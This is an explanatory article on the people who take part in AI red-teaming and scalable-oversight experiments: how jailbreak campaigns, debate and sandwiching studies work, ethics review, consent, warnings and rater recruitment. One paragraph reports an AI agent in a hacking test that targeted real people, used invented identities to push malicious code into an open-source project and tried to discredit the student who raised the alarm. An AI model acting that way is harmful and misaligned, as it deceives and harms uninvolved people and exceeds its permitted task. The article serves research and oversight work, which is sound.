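# Human participants in AI red-teaming and scalable oversight research

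## What people do in red-teaming and oversight experiments

Red-teaming and scalable oversight research both rely heavily on people whom AI developers and academic researchers pay or invite to test AI systems. Red-teamers look for a system's faults by trying to make it produce harmful or forbidden output. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check unaided. In experiments on these methods, participants with limited knowledge try to reach a correct judgement with some form of AI help, and researchers record how often they succeed. Participants may be company staff, hired specialists, students, volunteers or crowdworkers, who do paid tasks one at a time through an online platform. Developers train models on participants' ratings and cite their attacks in safety reports. Researchers treat participants' verdicts as evidence of whether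 a way of supervising AI works.

The term "red team" comes from the military. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, date its formal use in the US armed forces to the 1960s, when a red team modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a blue team represented the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the term for exercises in which testers think like an intruder, and AI companies followed. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Feffer and colleagues objected that this definition doesn't specify who should attack the system, with what resources, or what they must report afterwards. In the six exercises they examined, the attackers were hand-picked experts, crowds from a work platform or a public event, or language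 models that generated attacks automatically. Human attackers are called red-teamers, and Zhang, Milton and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*, also include permanent employees, volunteers and ordinary users among them.

Software now does much of the attacking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its flagship model in September, describes attacker models that write hostile prompts and adjust them as the target responds. People are still needed to decide what counts as harm and to come up with attacks that nobody had thought to automate. They are also needed because automated graders are limited by their training data. Feffer and colleagues point out that classifiers trained on an existing collection of offensive replies recognise only the sorts of offence in that collection.

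The case for using people is simpler in oversight experiments, which test a person's ability to reach the right answer. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a reader who has to give useful feedback on an AI system's long public policy report without understanding the science in it. An AI model can replace a person as the judge (the person or model that decides which answer is right), but it has its own weaknesses. Michael mentions one experiment in which the AI judge accepted the answer of a lone AI adviser about 90% of the time, although such an adviser argues for the wrong answer in half the cases.

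### From an instruction to a safety report

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), from the AI developer Anthropic, is an early and unusually full account of crowdworker red-teaming. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks from 324 US crowdworkers, 307 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from the freelance site Upwork. One attack went as follows.

The researchers who designed the task gave crowdworkers a warning about sensitive content, a short list of example topics, and an open-ended instruction to "make the AI behave badly" in conversation. Workers could choose their own topics, and the researchers advised them to stay within their own tolerance. Before starting, each worker wrote a line or two describing the attack they planned. The software then randomly assigned them one of several models without telling them which.

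Conversations usually lasted one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two candidate replies and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a bad reply and produced paired comparisons, which Anthropic wanted for training. The researchers did not define "harmful" because they considered the concept too complex and subjective, so they relied on the worker's own sense of it. When the conversation ended, the same worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. Each paid task consisted of five conversations.

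The researchers later drew 500 attacks on each of two models and had three other people, all from Upwork, read every transcript, score it on the scale the attackers had used and tag the kind of harm. They also sent these reviewers a short well-being survey. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was low. Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.32, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure.

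Anthropic used these second ratings only as a check and trained on the attackers' choices between pairs of replies. It fitted a scoring model to those choices to predict which of two replies a red-teamer would find less harmful, then used the scores in two ways. In rejection sampling, the system generated sixteen replies and kept the two that scored as least harmful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developers trained the language model itself to produce replies that score well. About 50 of the workers carried out some 80% of the attacks, so their judgments of which replies were more harmful presumably had a large influence on what the scoring model learned.

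The last step is publishing a result, which can depend on who did the rating. Developers often summarise red-teaming with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human rater or a model classifies as producing harmful output. Ganguli and colleagues could measure success by the attackers' own ratings or by a scoring model, and the paper's best-known finding depends on which is used. RLHF systems became harder to attack as they grew larger according to the model's scores, but the attackers' ratings showed no clear trend with size. The researchers concede in a footnote that they had trained the RLHF systems to maximise the model's score, which makes it the less independent measure. The finding could still be right, because the attackers' ratings are also noisy and could hide a real trend.

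### From a question to a verdict

The oversight experiments go back to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), which argued that safety research needed experiments on people, and that most safety researchers had no training in running them. The paper considered a plan to train AI systems on people's answers to questions about what they want. People answer such questions with limited knowledge and a range of biases, and only experiments on people, not advances in machine learning, would show how well a given way of asking works despite these limits.

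Irving and Askell were most interested in debate, in which two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers before a judge. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so the honest side wins if both sides are skilled. They thought this would depend on the judge, because a debate would lead a strong judge to better answers but might strengthen a weak judge's prejudices. Language models in 2019 could not hold such a debate, so Irving and Askell proposed that people play the debaters, using questions whose answers the experimenters knew but the judge did not.

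In one of the researchers' own informal trials, a debate on a question from theoretical computer science, the lay judge misunderstood the question and therefore sided with the liar. The honest debater did not know what the judge was thinking and so never corrected the mistake. For the next attempt, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a more general design called sandwiching, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) first tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The researcher picks a task on which the model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts, hence the name. Non-experts then supervise the model, or try to get reliable answers from it, without help from experts. At the end, the researcher uses experts' judgments or an answer key to assess how well the non-experts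 did. The non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a system more capable than any expert, except that someone can check their results. In the 2022 trial, people who questioned a fallible chatbot gave better answers than the chatbot alone or people working without it.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) combined sandwiching with debate. In one example from the experiment, the question came from a published set on long science-fiction stories. Readers who never met the judge had tested it first. It qualified only if most of the five readers given 45 seconds with the story got it wrong and every reader with unlimited time got it right. The researchers therefore knew the answer and had reason to think a glance at the text would not reveal it. They paired the right answer with the wrong one that readers had marked as the most tempting.

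The judge read the question and both answers, but not the story, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. In 91% of debates these first estimates were between 45% and 55%, so the judges usually started with little idea which answer was right. Two debaters who had the full text each defended an assigned answer. The debaters were people in most sessions and copies of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in one condition. Each wrote up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation, which the software marked as genuine. The judge saw the two speeches only after both were submitted, because debaters defending the wrong answer tend to take longer and the delay could give them away. The judge then replied with questions or doubts, revised the probabilities, and either asked for another round or stopped.

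When the judge stopped, the software revealed the right answer and computed a score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Suppose a judge asks for two more rounds and ends at 80% for one answer. If that answer is right, the score is log₂(0.8) − 0.1, or about −0.42. If it is wrong, p is 0.2 and the score falls to about −2.42. A judge who learned nothing and stopped at once on 50% would get −1. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they believe, and the small penalty per round discourages them from prolonging the debate until they have read the whole story in quotations. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to that debater's side. The scores appeared on leaderboards and did not affect the judges' hourly pay.

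To judge how well debate works, researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one adviser argues to the judge for an assigned answer, right or wrong. Michael and colleagues assigned the wrong answer half the time and gave the consultant twice as much space per turn as each debater, so that judges had as much to read in both conditions. They meant consultancy to represent a bad case of ordinary RLHF, where a person rates the output of a single system that knows more than the rater and may not be honest. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. When GPT-4 did the arguing, the researchers found no difference between the methods.

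### Four roles

People in these experiments fill four roles. An attacker tries to make a system fail. A rater rates how harmful an output is, and because there is no answer key for harm, the closest researchers can come to checking a rating is to compare it with another rater's. A judge chooses between answers, one of which is known to be correct, so researchers can count the judge's errors. The fourth role is a test subject, whose own performance is the result of the study. The clearest case is an uplift trial, in which researchers give some novices an AI system and others only ordinary resources. They then compare how well the two groups carry out a difficult or dangerous task, without asking anyone for an opinion of the AI.

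One person often fills several roles within an hour. Anthropic's crowdworkers attacked a model and then rated their own success, which could have biased the ratings, although their pay did not depend on them. The participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment supervised a chatbot and also took the same kind of test without it, so that the researchers could measure how much the chatbot helped. In Michael and colleagues' study, the same 19 people served as both debaters and judges. All were New York University employees, and six belonged to the research team.

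The overlap matters because protection tends to follow a person's formal status, which may not match what the person is doing. Wage and workplace safety laws cover employees. Crowdworkers are usually independent contractors, so much of that law does not apply to them and the platform's terms apply instead. Studies of human subjects normally need approval from an ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States. US research rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains and uses information, so a crowdworker's status depends partly on what the information is about. A crowdworker who attacks a chatbot arguably supplies information about the chatbot, but the same worker clearly supplies personal information when filling in a survey on age, ethnicity and disability, as 115 of Anthropic's 324 did.

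An outside expert who evaluates a model under contract may fall into neither group. The agreements these experts sign can protect the company more than the tester. Zhang and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements often keep red-teaming work hidden, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn how the work affects the people who do it.

### Human testing in 2026

Recent safety reports feature specialists with a narrow brief more prominently than crowds of general workers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model's safeguards against misuse for hacking. The institute's experts needed six hours of red-teaming to develop a universal jailbreak, a single technique that drew forbidden content from the model on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration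 error prevented the institute from confirming that the final version worked. The short time the experts needed is probably more informative about the safeguards than many failed attempts by untrained people would have been.

OpenAI also ran campaigns with outside experts against the biological and cyber safeguards, and reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak that those campaigns had found and verified. It does not report how many red-teamers took part in the campaigns or how many hours they worked. The "nearly 200 early-access partners" mentioned elsewhere in the card are a different group, who gave feedback on real uses of the model. In its system card for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, OpenAI did report that 65 red-teamers worked on the final candidates. No rule requires companies to report this number. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues found no standard for reporting, and the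 organisation had published examples of the harmful output it found in only three of their six cases.

Companies also pay outsiders for successful attacks. In March, OpenAI (2026), in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, invited the public to report risks of abuse that do not qualify as ordinary security flaws. A separate bounty on GPT-5.5's biological safeguards ran from 28 April to 27 July with a top reward of $25,000, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*. Entrants needed an invitation or a successful application, and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's outputs, their findings and their communications. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also lists external red-teaming and a live bug bounty among the model's tests. By September, automated tests used much of what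 human attackers had found. OpenAI assessed GPT-6 Astra partly on difficult requests written by human red-teamers, and derived some of its automated attackers from internal red-teaming exercises.

Oversight experiments are smaller and mostly reported outside the system cards. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), researchers recruited judges through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, to assess factual claims about COVID-19. They kept 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions after removing poor-quality work. The reported averages of 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies per participant suggest between 50 and 70 people in each condition.

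## Ethics review, consent and warnings

A researcher planning a study first has to establish whether it counts as research on human subjects. In the United States, the Common Rule sets the test. This set of federal regulations grew out of abuses in biomedical and behavioural research, and the federal government's online code, eCFR, still listed it under *Protection of Human Subjects* in June 2026. The health department's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it. A living person is also a human subject if the researcher obtains, uses or generates private information that identifies them. Interaction includes any communication between researcher and participant, so anyone who does a researcher's task on a platform meets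 that part of the definition. Research means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "about".

### Information about a worker and information from a worker

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish information about a worker from information that merely comes from one. When a crowdworker labels chatbot replies as harmful or harmless, the labels describe the replies, and researchers use them to train or measure a model without learning anything general about the worker. On this reading, the crowdworker is assisting the research team and is not a human subject. Kaushik and colleagues argue that researchers often label small datasets themselves without being considered subjects of their own research, so a crowdworker who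 does the same job should have the same status. They consider it absurd that a looser reading would also make a human subject of every laboratory member who passes a result to a colleague.

By the same reasoning, a judge whose accuracy the researchers score is a human subject, because the score is information about the judge's performance. This holds even if the experiment is about debate rather than the judges. Kaushik and colleagues point out that research rarely aims at knowledge of particular individuals. A study of how a treatment affects blood pressure is about everyone with the disease, but the patients whose blood pressure the researchers measure are still subjects. The definition also covers researchers who take part in their own experiments, which would make the six members of Michael and colleagues' team who debated and judged subjects of their own study.

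Red-teamers are harder to classify, because the same task can make them research subjects in one study and not in another. In an earlier experiment that Kaushik and colleagues describe, one group of crowdworkers earned $0.15 for each question they wrote about a passage. A second group earned the same, plus another $0.15 for each question that fooled an AI model. Fooling a model is similar to red-teaming, and if the researchers had wanted only the questions, the workers might not have been subjects. But the researchers compared the two groups to learn how the set-up changed people's behaviour, so the workers were clearly subjects.

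Red-teamers also become human subjects if a researcher analyses their answers to a mood survey to find out how attacking a model affects people. A review board would then have to look at the attacks as well as the questionnaire, since any distress would come from the attacks. If the researcher reads the answers only to check that nobody is in difficulty, it is less clear whether the red-teamers are subjects. Kaushik and colleagues accept that collecting personal details for payment doesn't make someone a subject, but the word "uses" in the definition is broad and could cover a welfare check. A researcher who never asks how red-teamers feel is therefore less likely to need review than one who does, which is somewhat perverse.

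Ethics boards disagree about which studies count as human-subjects research. Whittier College's board says that interviewing students about cafeteria menus may not count. Loyola University's board counts any study that the researcher will publish and that involves interviews, assessments, surveys or observations of people, whatever the topic. The safest course is to ask the board before recruiting anyone. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 crowdsourcing papers at three leading language-processing conferences between 2015 and 2020, of which only 14 mentioned ethics review or an exemption from it. Some of the others may have had review.

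An exempt study still has human subjects, but its risk is low enough that most of the rule doesn't apply. The exemption that best fits an oversight experiment is for "benign behavioral interventions" with adults who agree in advance. The interventions must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to do lasting harm, and the investigator must have no reason to expect that people will find them offensive or embarrassing. HHS gives online games and puzzles as examples. Judging debates about short stories seems to qualify, while red-teaming that calls for hate speech probably doesn't, because the offence is foreseeable. A separate exemption for surveys applies only to studies made up of surveys, interviews, educational tests or observation of public behaviour, so adding a mood survey to a red-teaming session would not make the session eligible.

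Kaushik and colleagues also write that only a review board can certify a study as exempt. Federal regulations require a board's involvement only for certain exempt categories, such as studies that record responses in a form that readily identifies people, though an institution's own policy can require more.

When a study is not exempt, the board must find that the researcher has minimised the risks and that those risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and knowledge. The selection of subjects must be fair, with particular attention to groups vulnerable to undue influence, including economically disadvantaged people. This is relevant to recruiting on a platform where people depend on the income. Under the rule, boards should also not count the long-range effects of applying the findings among the risks of the research. The rule therefore does not require a board to ask whether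 publishing a successful attack could endanger people outside the study, and the researcher must raise that question elsewhere.

### Splitting a study in two

Kaushik and colleagues identified a way round the rule in which researchers split a study between two teams, without changing how they treat anyone. A single team doing the whole study would need review. When the work is split, the first team collects data from crowdworkers, trains a model on it and publishes the dataset with code numbers in place of names. This team may not need review because it has analysed nothing about the workers. The second team downloads the dataset and uses it to study the workers. It may not need review either, because it has never interacted with them and holds no identifying information.

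Several teams released language datasets with coded worker identities. Geva and colleagues later used these datasets to show that models trained on some workers' examples did not generalize well to examples written by others. They also trained models to predict which worker had written a given text.

A single team can get the same result by dividing its work into two protocols. Under the first, it gathers information both from and about the workers but analyses only the information from them. It then removes the names and submits a second protocol to analyse the information about them.

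Removing names protects workers from some later uses of the data but doesn't affect how they are treated during collection. In a split study, no independent person has asked whether the researchers warned workers or let them stop. This gap matters more for red-teaming than for most crowdwork. Kaushik and colleagues mention a study in which crowdworkers tried to get unsafe replies from a chatbot. The researchers also classified the kinds of offensive language in the workers' messages, so a later analyst could infer which workers were most willing to use each kind, or best at it.

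Kaushik and colleagues propose adding the word "releases" to the list of things an investigator may do with information, so that publishing a dataset about workers would count. This change would not stop one team from splitting its own study, since that team releases nothing. They therefore suggest that boards review a series of related studies together. The drawback is that researchers would have to predict their questions, and in machine learning they often think of them only after they have the data.

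Kaushik and colleagues would rely on employment and workplace safety law to protect workers who are not human subjects, rather than extend the research rules to them. This is reasonable in principle, but crowdworkers are usually contractors, so those who red-team chatbots may currently have neither kind of protection.

### Companies and other countries

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and institutions can agree to apply it more widely. Red-teaming that a company pays for itself, with no federal involvement and no such agreement, is outside the rule. Testing an upcoming model for faults may also be outside it, because that is product testing unless the company also designs the exercise to produce generalizable knowledge.

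Some companies use ethics review boards. Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) note in *Locating Risk* that Microsoft Research has an accredited board, and that other companies can hire an outside board or work with a university that has one. These boards review research, often because academic journals and conferences require approval. Crowdwork that a company doesn't intend to publish may get an internal compliance check, which outsiders can't easily examine, or no review at all.

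Qian and colleagues interviewed 23 task designers (16 in industry and seven in academia), the people who write and post the work. One industry designer said a quality assurance department checked every part of a task before release, which seemed unusual. Another had internal guidelines on informing workers but said nobody would be disciplined for ignoring them. All the academic designers had been through ethics review and said their boards had deemed their studies exempt. They described approval as a one-time requirement at the start, with no oversight afterwards.

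*What Is a Human Subject*, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, uses almost the same wording as the American definition, including "about whom". A researcher there who hires crowdworkers to label outputs would also have to ask whether the information is about the workers. The definition is one university's policy, not national law, so it does not determine what a company in Singapore has to do.

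### What people agree to

People can only consent to what they know about, whether or not an ethics board is involved. Qian and colleagues begin with a composite case, based on documented incidents, in which a task called "Emotion Detection in Text Conversations" uses messages to a suicide crisis line. The title is accurate, but a worker could not guess the content from it. For red-teaming, the description also has to cover what people will do, because they write harmful material as well as read it, and someone who can read abuse without much trouble may still not want to write it.

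Consent also has to include a real option to stop, and on crowdwork platforms the prospect of losing pay makes stopping harder. One task designer told workers that they could withdraw "without any penalty". Another told them that leaving midway would not affect them negatively, but also said that they would lose their pay. For a worker forty minutes into an hour-long task, losing that pay is a penalty. In a second study, *Worker Discretion Advised*, Qian, Suh and colleagues (2025) spoke to workers themselves. One had found part of a task stressful and saw "no option than to complete it". Several thought that a worker who stops because of the content should receive at least part of the payment. One task designer agreed and said that the data from an unfinished task would still be useful. Paying for the time already worked seems the minimum, since otherwise workers lose more pay by withdrawing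 the longer they have endured the task.

A consent form should state whether the developer will train models on the data, whether researchers will publish it, and whether other teams may use it for purposes not yet foreseen. It should not promise that removing names makes people anonymous, because researchers have trained models to recognise workers by their writing. This is especially important for red-teamers, because abuse they wrote on instruction can look like their own opinion when read out of context.

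Researchers promise to keep participants' identities and records confidential, and companies often ask participants to keep the work secret, as OpenAI did in its biological bounty. Participants need to see these secrecy terms before they accept, and the terms should leave them free to discuss the work with a doctor or therapist and to complain to whoever reviewed the study.

### How much to warn people

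Risk disclosure means telling participants before they accept a task what distressing content or demands it may involve. Two studies led by Qian are the most direct evidence on how people handle it in this kind of work. One interviewed 23 task designers, nine of whom had posted tasks that asked workers to write adversarial prompts. For the other, *Worker Discretion Advised*, the researchers held sessions of about an hour with 15 task designers, 11 crowdworkers and three platform representatives. The sessions were individual so that workers could speak freely about the people who paid them. Participants first proposed their own ways of disclosing risk, then criticised mock-up warnings. These ranged from a bare label for sensitive content, through categories and keywords, to examples with a severity scale.

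The designers interviewed had no common standard for warnings. Some thought that an honest description of the task was enough. One used a notice that there "might be sensitive or controversial material". Another put "toxicity" and "minority groups" in the platform's keyword field and stated in the task that it involved hate speech or stereotypes. One warned workers that they might feel "fear and depression". The designers also guessed how much people could tolerate. One assumed that regular internet users had already seen similar material, while another went through the material with colleagues to agree on a limit. Qian and colleagues found that these estimates were based on intuition, without direct input from workers.

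Words like "sensitive" work poorly in warnings because people interpret them differently. In the co-design sessions, one designer thought the word meant private information about workers, another thought it meant topics that upset only some people, and a third thought of the notices shown before films. One worker had been upset by a task whose designer had apparently seen nothing sensitive in it. Describing the actual material avoids this problem. A platform representative suggested adding odds, such as a 1 in 100 chance of seeing a certain kind of content. That could work for labelling, where a researcher can sample the material in advance. In red-teaming, the content depends partly on what the participant tries, so the researcher would have to estimate the odds from a pilot.

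#### Detail and recruitment

Many task designers feared that detailed warnings would put people off. Workers in the sessions wanted the detail to help them decide whether to accept a task, although some looked first at whether it paid well or seemed fun. One said that before accepting an image task, "I want to know [...] what they actually contain". Another had abandoned a task because the content was too "brutal", which suggests that vague warnings can lead workers to quit partway through a task instead of declining it at the start.

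Neither study measured whether specific warnings reduce the number of people who sign up. Researchers could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning workers to see different warnings for the same task. On Kaushik and colleagues' reading, such an experiment would clearly be human-subjects research, since its purpose is to learn how workers behave.

#### Filters and choice

Platforms can also let workers block whole categories of tasks. One designer predicted that most workers would turn on such a filter, leaving too few for the research. Another designer thought a single "sensitive" category would be so broad that workers would miss tasks they would have accepted. Three workers preferred to decide task by task because a filter might reduce their income, and another wanted filters for particular kinds of content. One said that protecting mental health was worth having fewer tasks to choose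 from.

Filters and consent forms depend on people knowing their own limits. Many workers in the sessions thought they knew theirs, but one had realized that tasks showing injuries were off limits only after seeing a violent scene, and another had become used to harmful content over time. A choice made when joining a platform is therefore weak evidence of consent to a task months later, and people need to be able to change their minds once they have started.

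One platform representative would limit tasks about self-harm to people with relevant expertise. This conflicts with many designers' wish for a varied sample, and screening people for vulnerability also raises problems. Another representative proposed letting workers choose between one harmful question and several harmless ones for the same pay, but Qian and colleagues doubt that platforms have enough harmless work to offer. Workers considered extra pay for distressing tasks fair, but one designer worried that people sensitive to the content would accept the tasks "without even looking back".

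#### Warnings and the quality of the data

Task designers disagreed about whether warnings make answers better or worse. Some feared priming, where a warning leads people to expect certain content and changes how they respond to it. One designer therefore described a study of people's concerns about sensitive topics as a request for opinions about a computer system. Another left the platform's sensitivity filter off because the study needed people who would react to the material. But a designer who had failed to warn workers noticed more short, vague answers, and took them as a sign that workers were avoiding the subject. Others believed that honest warnings earned them a good reputation and more careful workers.

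All of this is opinion and recollection. The co-design study recruited largely through referrals, and most of its workers had stayed in the work. Qian and colleagues recommend specific warnings but also cite evidence that some warnings can increase anxiety beforehand, especially in people who have experienced trauma. The main reason to give details is consent, and that reason would hold even if the details deterred some recruits.

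The worry that a warning will prime participants has some merit when a researcher wants a spontaneous reaction to a text. It matters much less in red-teaming, because red-teamers already know that the aim is to produce harmful output, and a warning about the likely content reveals nothing that the study needs to hide.

### Judges who read arguments for false answers

In oversight experiments, researchers have better reasons for withholding information. They deliberately show people persuasive arguments for false answers, and if the judges knew which arguments were false, the experiment couldn't test their judgment.

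Having a debater defend a wrong answer need not deceive the judge. A judge who knows that one of the two debaters is doing this has agreed to hear misleading arguments. In Michael and colleagues' study, the judges also took turns as debaters, so they knew how the debates worked. Hiding the experimental condition need not be deception either. Anthropic didn't tell its crowdworkers which model they were attacking, but they knew they were attacking a model.

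Deception begins when the researcher misleads people about what they are taking part in, for example by introducing a consultant to judges as a helpful assistant when it argues for the wrong answer half the time. One scientific argument for doing this is that judges who expect lies may be more suspicious than ordinary chatbot users, so the experiment could overstate how well people resist a misleading adviser.

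The Common Rule allows researchers to deceive participants within limits. According to HHS, a study that deceives people about its nature or purposes can keep the exemption for benign interventions only if participants agree in advance to being unaware of those things or misled about them. A consent form could state, for example, that some of the information in the study may be false and that the researchers will explain its full purpose at the end. This prepares judges for falsehoods without telling them which information is false. A study that deceives people without this agreement is not automatically forbidden, but it loses the exemption, and a board then has to weigh its risks and consent procedure. The same condition could apply if a task description is so vague that it misleads workers about the study's purpose.

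As a practical test, researchers should disclose any fact that could reasonably lead someone to refuse to take part. Judges need not be told the right answer, which side is honest, which condition they are in or, usually, the hypothesis, because few people would decline over these and knowing them would ruin the measurement. Judges should be told that they may read false statements or distressing content. They should also be told the subject matter if a false belief about it could affect what they do afterwards. Before asking a board to approve greater concealment, a researcher should run a pilot with a general notice and see whether it changes judges' behaviour.

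After the judge has finished, the researcher has to correct any false beliefs the experiment may have left. How much work this takes depends on the question. Michael and colleagues showed their judges the right answer after each debate about a science-fiction story, and the judges needed little further correction. The COVID-19 claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* need more careful correction, because someone who leaves with a false belief may act on it or pass it on.

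For such topics, the debriefing should do more than state that some arguments were false. It should identify each false claim the judge saw, give the correct answer with the evidence for it, and point out any invented or misleading support, because people can remember a vivid detail after forgetting which answer was right. It should also explain that the researchers assigned the adviser the side it argued. Otherwise a judge may take the argument for the AI's best assessment or the researchers' own view. Researchers should tell judges who chose the wrong answer that the experiment was designed to make this likely. Asking these judges the question again after the debriefing would show whether the correction had worked.

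If judges learn the answer after every question, they also learn how often they were fooled, and that may change how they judge the next one. A researcher who needs to avoid this has to hold the corrections until the end, and some people will have left by then. One task designer in the interviews noticed that the platform offered its feedback form only to workers who finished. Another adapted a survey tool so that a form opened whenever someone tried to leave early. Researchers could use the same method to debrief people who leave early.

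### People who never agreed to take part

Consent and debriefing depend on the researcher knowing who the participants are. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in a hacking test had targeted real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and that one agent had used invented identities to push an open-source project to approve malicious code. Neither the project's maintainer nor the student who warned the maintainer had agreed to take part. The agent then tried to discredit the student, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

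## Recruiting, paying and instructing red-teamers

The people who agree to take part in red-teaming affect much of what it finds. A campaign may turn up no racist output because the model rarely produces any, because none of the red-teamers would have recognised it, because they earned more by looking for something else, or because nobody asked them to look for it.

### Who attacks

Crowds tend to try attacks that succeed quickly. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared in 2024, crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and people at live events could complete only one task. Harms that take longer to elicit could go untested. Subject experts had more time and computing power, and some worked on versions of the model without its safety guardrails. They explored different risks in more detail, but their better access makes it hard to say how much their expertise contributed.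 None of the six exercises gave a crowd ample time and open-ended instructions, which would help to answer that question.

Employees know the system and can get faults fixed. But they are also likely to share the assumptions of the colleagues who built it, and they have an interest in its release. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend blocking a model, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to enforce it. All six exercises found harmful behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model.

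Contracted experts are most useful where a lay person can't tell a dangerous answer from a convincing imitation. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 practitioners who make or use red-teaming datasets. One pointed out that a model asked for a weapon may give inaccurate or fictional instructions. A crowdworker would probably count this as a successful attack, but a specialist could tell whether the instructions would work. The specialist's expertise may not help in judging other harms, such as a chatbot humiliating a teenager.

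Published exercises now seem to favour specialists. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 exercises with human attackers. It lists nine that used subject experts, four that used experienced red-teamers, two that used crowdworkers and one that was open to the general public.

A developer can also advertise for red-teamers and select from the applicants. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people to attack its safeguards, mostly through a page on its public website. Applicants described their experience and answered open-ended questions. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, graded the answers from 1 to 5 for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic admitted the highest scorers. Sorting a large pool this way takes little effort, although it favours people who write well about themselves. Scoring ethics makes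 sense because successful participants learn how to get dangerous material out of a model, but a few written answers are weak evidence of character.

Some people join an open programme for reasons other than red-teaming, such as free use of the model. In its total of red-teaming queries from a bounty programme, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counted only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the safety classifier. Without such a filter, ordinary use would make the testing look more extensive than it was. However, the filter could also exclude the queries of a very good red-teamer whose attempts the classifier rarely detected.

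Public events attract a different group of people. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, sorted conversations from several sources into twenty topics. About 21% of the attacks by Anthropic's crowdworkers were requests for help with malicious acts. People at DEF CON, a hacker convention, more often sought passwords and personal data. They also produced 359 conversations about mathematics, compared with seven from Anthropic's crowdworkers and one from STAR's own red-teamers. The tasks organisers set can explain such differences as easily as the people who take part, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of recruitment.

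The same analysis included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. About 30% of these concerned advice and recommendations, a topic that made up at most 1.3% of the attacks in any of the three exercises. Users may flag useless answers as well as harmful ones, which probably explains part of the difference. The difference still suggests that people told to attack a model spend little time on the problems that most often annoy or harm its users.

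### Whose rating counts

Weidinger and colleagues report that most red-teamers in earlier exercises identified as white, heterosexual and without disabilities. This matters when the harm being tested for is an insult to people outside those groups. For STAR, the researchers recruited 313 people spread evenly across gender and ethnic groups. In January 2024, 225 of them held 8,360 conversations with a language model, and 286 rated conversations. Many did both.

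The researchers sometimes instructed red-teamers to draw out hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. They normally gave those conversations to raters from that group, so Black women would rate an attempt to produce stereotypes about Black women. Two raters scored each conversation on a four-point scale for whether the model had broken the rule, and wrote down their reasons. If their scores differed by two or more points, a third person from the same group read both explanations and added a rating, and the researchers kept all three.

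To find out whether matching raters to the targeted group made a difference, Weidinger and colleagues also sent some of these conversations to people outside the group. Members alone rated 59% of all the conversations, outsiders alone rated 24%, and both rated the remaining 17%. The researchers report that matching led to "more sensitive annotations".

The STAR paper gives two reasons for preferring raters from the targeted group. Members are more likely to know the stereotypes people use against them, and they have a better claim to decide what offends them. Researchers could test the first reason using the raters' written explanations. If an outsider missed a coded insult, a good explanation from a member should change the outsider's mind. The second reason would hold even if outsiders spotted every insult, because it concerns who has the right to judge.

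Neither reason shows that the more sensitive rating is correct. Two or three people cannot represent everyone who shares their race and gender, and members of a group disagree with one another, which is why the researchers needed a third rater. A developer also has to decide whether an output broke its policy, and someone can find a reply insulting without thinking that it did. In a simple majority vote, outsiders could outnumber the only people who understood an insult. It is probably fairest, then, to give members the greater say on whether a text demeans them, to settle the policy question separately, and to publish members' and outsiders' ratings side by side.

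STAR also matched attackers to the groups they targeted. Members of each group wrote half of the attacks on it, because the researchers expected them to know the common tropes and so imitate malicious users more realistically. This argument is weaker than the one for matched raters, so a study that needs group members as raters may not need them as attackers. Many malicious users don't belong to the groups they abuse and may attack them quite differently, and people can find it distressing to write abuse about their own group.

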